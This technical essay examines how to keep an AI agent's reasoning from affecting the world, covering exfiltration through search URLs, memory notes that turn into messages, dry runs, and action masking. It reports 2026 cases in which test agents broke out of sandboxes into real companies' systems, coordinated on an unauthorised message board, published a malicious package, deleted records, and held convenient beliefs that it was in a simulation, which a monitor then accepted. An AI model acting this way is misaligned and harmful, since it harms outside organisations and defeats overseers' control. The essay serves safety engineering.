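One way to make this exact is to write f(s) for the part of the environment state that matters, such as the contents of the customer table. The border is good enough if, for every step z that the runtime allows as thinking and every possible value v,

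|P(f(s′) = v | s, z) − P(f(s′) = v | s, wait)| ≤ ε.

Here "wait" means the agent does nothing for the same length of time, and ε is the largest difference the company will accept. Comparing thinking with waiting rules out only changes that the thinking causes, not those that would have happened anyway, such as customers renewing their contracts.

The right size for ε depends on how often the agent thinks and how bad a change would be. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and the agent takes a million internal steps a day, those steps could cause around ten unwanted changes daily. Losing ten customer records matters far more than adding ten stray lines to a log. Telling the agent in a prompt that the border holds doesn't enforce it, so the engineer also has to consider every route from a step to the customer table, including routes through other programs, and then test whether the inequality holds.

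Often the most important boundary is between writing a command and running it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them and no email went out. If it had saved one where another program runs files automatically, writing the script could have been enough to cause harm.

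### Searches, test code, notes and messages

Even when an agent searches the web only to gather information, it sends its query to a server that somebody else runs. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Its post *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* reports that some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, even if no product matches. One agent searched for the date of an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post, and a retailer's site turned the query into the address of a new page, which search engines could then index.

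The addresses of these pages sometimes contained earlier agents' guesses, though the pages themselves held no answers. A later agent came across several of these addresses and correctly concluded that other AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle. A LessWrong post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, compares the pages to the pheromone trails that ants leave. The comparison fits the mechanism, but in Anthropic's example the agent recognised the trail and dismissed it, which falls short of coordination. Still, each search was an external action by the definitions used here, because it added something to the web that the next agent could find.

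A request that changes nothing on the server can still carry information out. A 100-character web address can hold 600 bits if each character can be any of 64 symbols, while a random twelve-character password drawn from the same symbols takes 72. An agent with permission only to read web pages can therefore send a secret to whoever runs the site.

Running code in a test environment counts as an internal step if the environment is sealed. CoALA's criterion is whether the agent alone controls the machine. This is harder to meet than it looks, because useful code usually needs software packages from outside the environment. Once the machine can fetch packages from a server, the environment's boundary includes that server and anything the server can reach.

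Notes in long-term memory work differently, because they affect the world only after a delay. CoALA files them under internal actions. In Auton, a background program studies each failed task and stores a short written lesson, which the agent retrieves when a similar task comes up. Cao and colleagues write the resulting policy as π(a | s, m, L), where L is the lesson. Storing L leaves the environment state s alone, so their rule holds for that step. But the probability of the next state is

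P(s′ | s, m, L) = Σ π(a | s, m, L) · T(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a,

and L appears in it. Suppose the records agent normally chooses a safe query 90% of the time. If it has stored the mistaken lesson that an expired end date always means a former customer, that might fall to 20%. The note itself deleted nobody, yet it raised the chance of deleting paying customers from 10% to 80%.

Cao and colleagues plan to train a specialised model on the accumulated lessons. Training only on successful attempts should remove some of the bad lessons, but a mistake that is counted as a success could end up in the model's weights, and deleting the note would then no longer remove it.

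A message to another copy of the same model is internal only if the copies together count as one agent. Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar question about two robots with the same code and experiences, and observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around oneself. For an engineer, it is safer to treat every separately running copy as part of the others' environment, because a message from one can lead another to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during tests in July 2026, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems. A second agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline on a shared message board. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on.

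OpenAI had not set up that message board. Unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents found the notes and realised that they could reply. A note stored as a memory can therefore become a message if anyone else can open it, and the agent may not know who can.

### Plan-only modes, dry runs and undo

The simplest way to enforce a border is to have the surrounding program block certain tool calls. Coding agents such as Claude Code offer a *plan-only mode*, in which the agent can read files and propose changes but can't make them until a person approves the plan. However, the person approves only a description, and the agent may still do something else afterwards. Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, is stricter. It can save its plan as a file and later make exactly the changes in that file.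 It won't apply the plan if its record of the servers has changed since it made the plan.

*Read-only permissions* make the system that holds the data block any changes the agent attempts. An engineer can give the records agent a database account that can read rows but not change them, or connect it to a *replica*, a copy that receives updates from the main database and accepts no other changes. The restriction works however badly the agent reasons, as long as the account has no other powers. Some databases let a plain query call a stored function that writes data, so the engineer has to check those functions too.

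A *dry run* reports what a command would do without doing it, but a small change in wording can make the command run. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, putting EXPLAIN in front of a deletion makes the database describe how it would find the rows. Putting EXPLAIN ANALYZE in front makes it delete the rows and time the deletion. An agent that mistakes EXPLAIN ANALYZE for a dry run will therefore carry out the deletion it meant to inspect.

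The agent could avoid this by running the deletion inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database makes permanent only on a final command. It deletes the rows, counts them, checks whether any belong to customers who have renewed, and then cancels. Nobody else sees the rows disappear. But other programs have to wait to change those rows while the transaction is open, so if the agent reasons for eight minutes before cancelling, it could hold up the company's staff for that long. Cancelling also won't recall an email that the deletion triggered.

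Staging a change makes it reversible, whereas a dry run only imitates it. A system can mark records as deleted for a month before erasing them, edit a separate branch of a program's code, or hold an outgoing email for thirty seconds before sending it. Staging gives the agent real feedback, which a dry run may not, but it helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the change becomes permanent.

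### Auton's masking rule

An engineer can also limit the agent to a list of permitted actions. In Cao and colleagues' sample file, an agent that reviews code may use only two GitHub tools, one that fetches a proposed change and one that posts a comment. It has no tool for merging the change. It can also call a helper agent that checks style. The helper has its own file, so an engineer has to read both files to know everything the reviewing agent can affect.

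A list of tools can't distinguish a harmless deletion from a disastrous one, since both use the same tool. Auton therefore has rules that each accept or reject a complete action, and C is the set of actions that pass them all. The framework rescales the model's original probabilities π_raw over that set:

π_safe(a | s) = π_raw(a | s) / (the sum of π_raw over all actions in C)

if a is in C, and 0 if it isn't. Cao and colleagues point out that this keeps the safe actions in their original order, so if the model preferred one safe action to another, it still does. That is true of the formula. But a language model writes an action token by token, and the runtime applies the rules as it writes, by giving zero probability to any token that would lead to an unsafe action. This gives a different result.

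Suppose the records agent's command begins with "delete" with probability 0.9 and "archive" with probability 0.1. After "delete", the model writes the one safe ending 10% of the time and an ending that removes paying customers the other 90%. After "archive", it always writes the same safe ending. The original probabilities of the two safe commands are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, totaling 0.19.

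| Safe command | Original probability | Rescaled over whole commands | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.09 | 47% | 90% |
| Archive | 0.10 | 53% | 10% |

Token-by-token masking leaves "delete" available as the first token because a safe ending is still possible. It then removes the unsafe endings, so the one safe ending becomes certain and the safe deletion gets the full 0.9 probability. This makes the safe deletion nine times as likely as archiving, whereas the formula keeps archiving slightly more likely, as it was originally.

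To match the formula, the runtime would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would finish safely from there. That chance is 0.1 after "delete" and 1 after "archive", but masking treats both as 1. Computing the chance exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and there are usually far too many to do that. The runtime could instead ban every token that might lead to an unsafe ending, but then it would ban "delete", and the agent could never make the permitted deletion.

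An easy way to get the formula's percentages is to let the model write whole commands and discard unsafe ones until a safe one appears. In the example, this takes 1/0.19, or about 5.3, attempts on average. This method filters finished actions, an approach Cao and colleagues reject as fragile because its rules must foresee every possible violation. Their own set C has the same weakness because it depends on the same kind of rules.

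Masking does block every command that the rules reject, which is the more important part of the guarantee. The change in order still matters if some permitted commands are riskier than others, as permanent deletion is riskier than archiving. The rules can miss unsafe actions for two further reasons. First, as Cao and colleagues define them, the rules are based only on the action, but whether it is safe to delete a particular customer depends on whether that customer has renewed. Second, the rules cover only external actions, so if an engineer has classified web searches as reasoning, the mask doesn't apply to them.

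### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, two developers disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had broken into other companies' systems. Both were testing how well their models could find and exploit security flaws and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, with no route to the internet or to OpenAI's internal systems. It had also meant the agents to work separately. The sandboxes shared one internal server that supplied software packages, and the agents used it both to communicate and to reach the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists what they affected:

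- They overloaded the package server, which went down on July 4.
- At Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, they ran code on 41 production machines between July 11 and 13. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.
- They used another organisation's customer account to store files, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.
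- By July 19, they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents were looking for answers to their test questions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The longer agents reasoned, the more likely they were to find and join the board. This makes sense if their reasoning includes tool calls, because each call is another chance to cross the border. If each call independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing, an agent that makes 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of crossing at least once.

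An OpenAI team had already noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert on June 27 led staff to a test that was still running, but they decided not to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the package server and the tests resumed on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

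OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning traces, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so their analysis can't settle what OpenAI should have noticed in May or June.

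Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Only about 1 run in 23,500 involved a break-in, so a few hundred trial runs would probably not have turned one up, but a single run would have been enough to check whether the machines could reach the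 internet.

The organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records from its target. The first search missed the January incident because it didn't include the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

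### When the agent relies on the border

Telling an agent that nothing it does is real changes what it has reason to do. Suppose the agent would gain 1 from an attack if it is in a simulation and lose 1,000 if it isn't. The attack is worth making only if the probability that the targets are real is below about 0.1%. An agent that trusts the prompt may put the probability below that and attack, even though it would never attack a system it knew to be real. A false claim that the test is sealed can therefore be more dangerous than no claim.

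In July, Anthropic explained its incidents largely in this way, but it withdrew part of that explanation in a later assessment. When researchers showed Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, it was much more likely to recognise a real system than it had been at the time. They also reran the model from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation because that belief let it continue. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

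Anthropic now advises its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

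Several layers are much stronger than one, but they can share a weak point, as two checks by the same model can. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, used the same credential for the package server. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. An agent's reasoning can't affect a rule that blocks network connections, because the rule doesn't take that reasoning as input.

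Anthropic's new practices nearly meet the requirements for a good enough border. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone checks this before every test. The model under test first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, because a border that holds against one model may not hold against a more capable one. During the test, a monitor that has been given the permitted scope can end the run. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier can also block a tool call before it runs. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests, it still found various configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none had caused external harm.

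Even this sandbox has to allow one outside connection, because the model usually runs on a different computer. The agent's thoughts pass through that connection.

Tighter limits on access can also leave the agent without something it needs. OpenAI traces some of the earliest problems to a training task in May that required online files the agent had no permission to reach. The agent tried to get around the block, and similar tasks led other agents to leave notes asking for missing files. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to confirm that every task can be solved within the rules, and OpenAI is training its models to stop and report when one can't. If the records agent's account doesn't let it see the table of renewals, it needs a permitted way to report that without changing the records.
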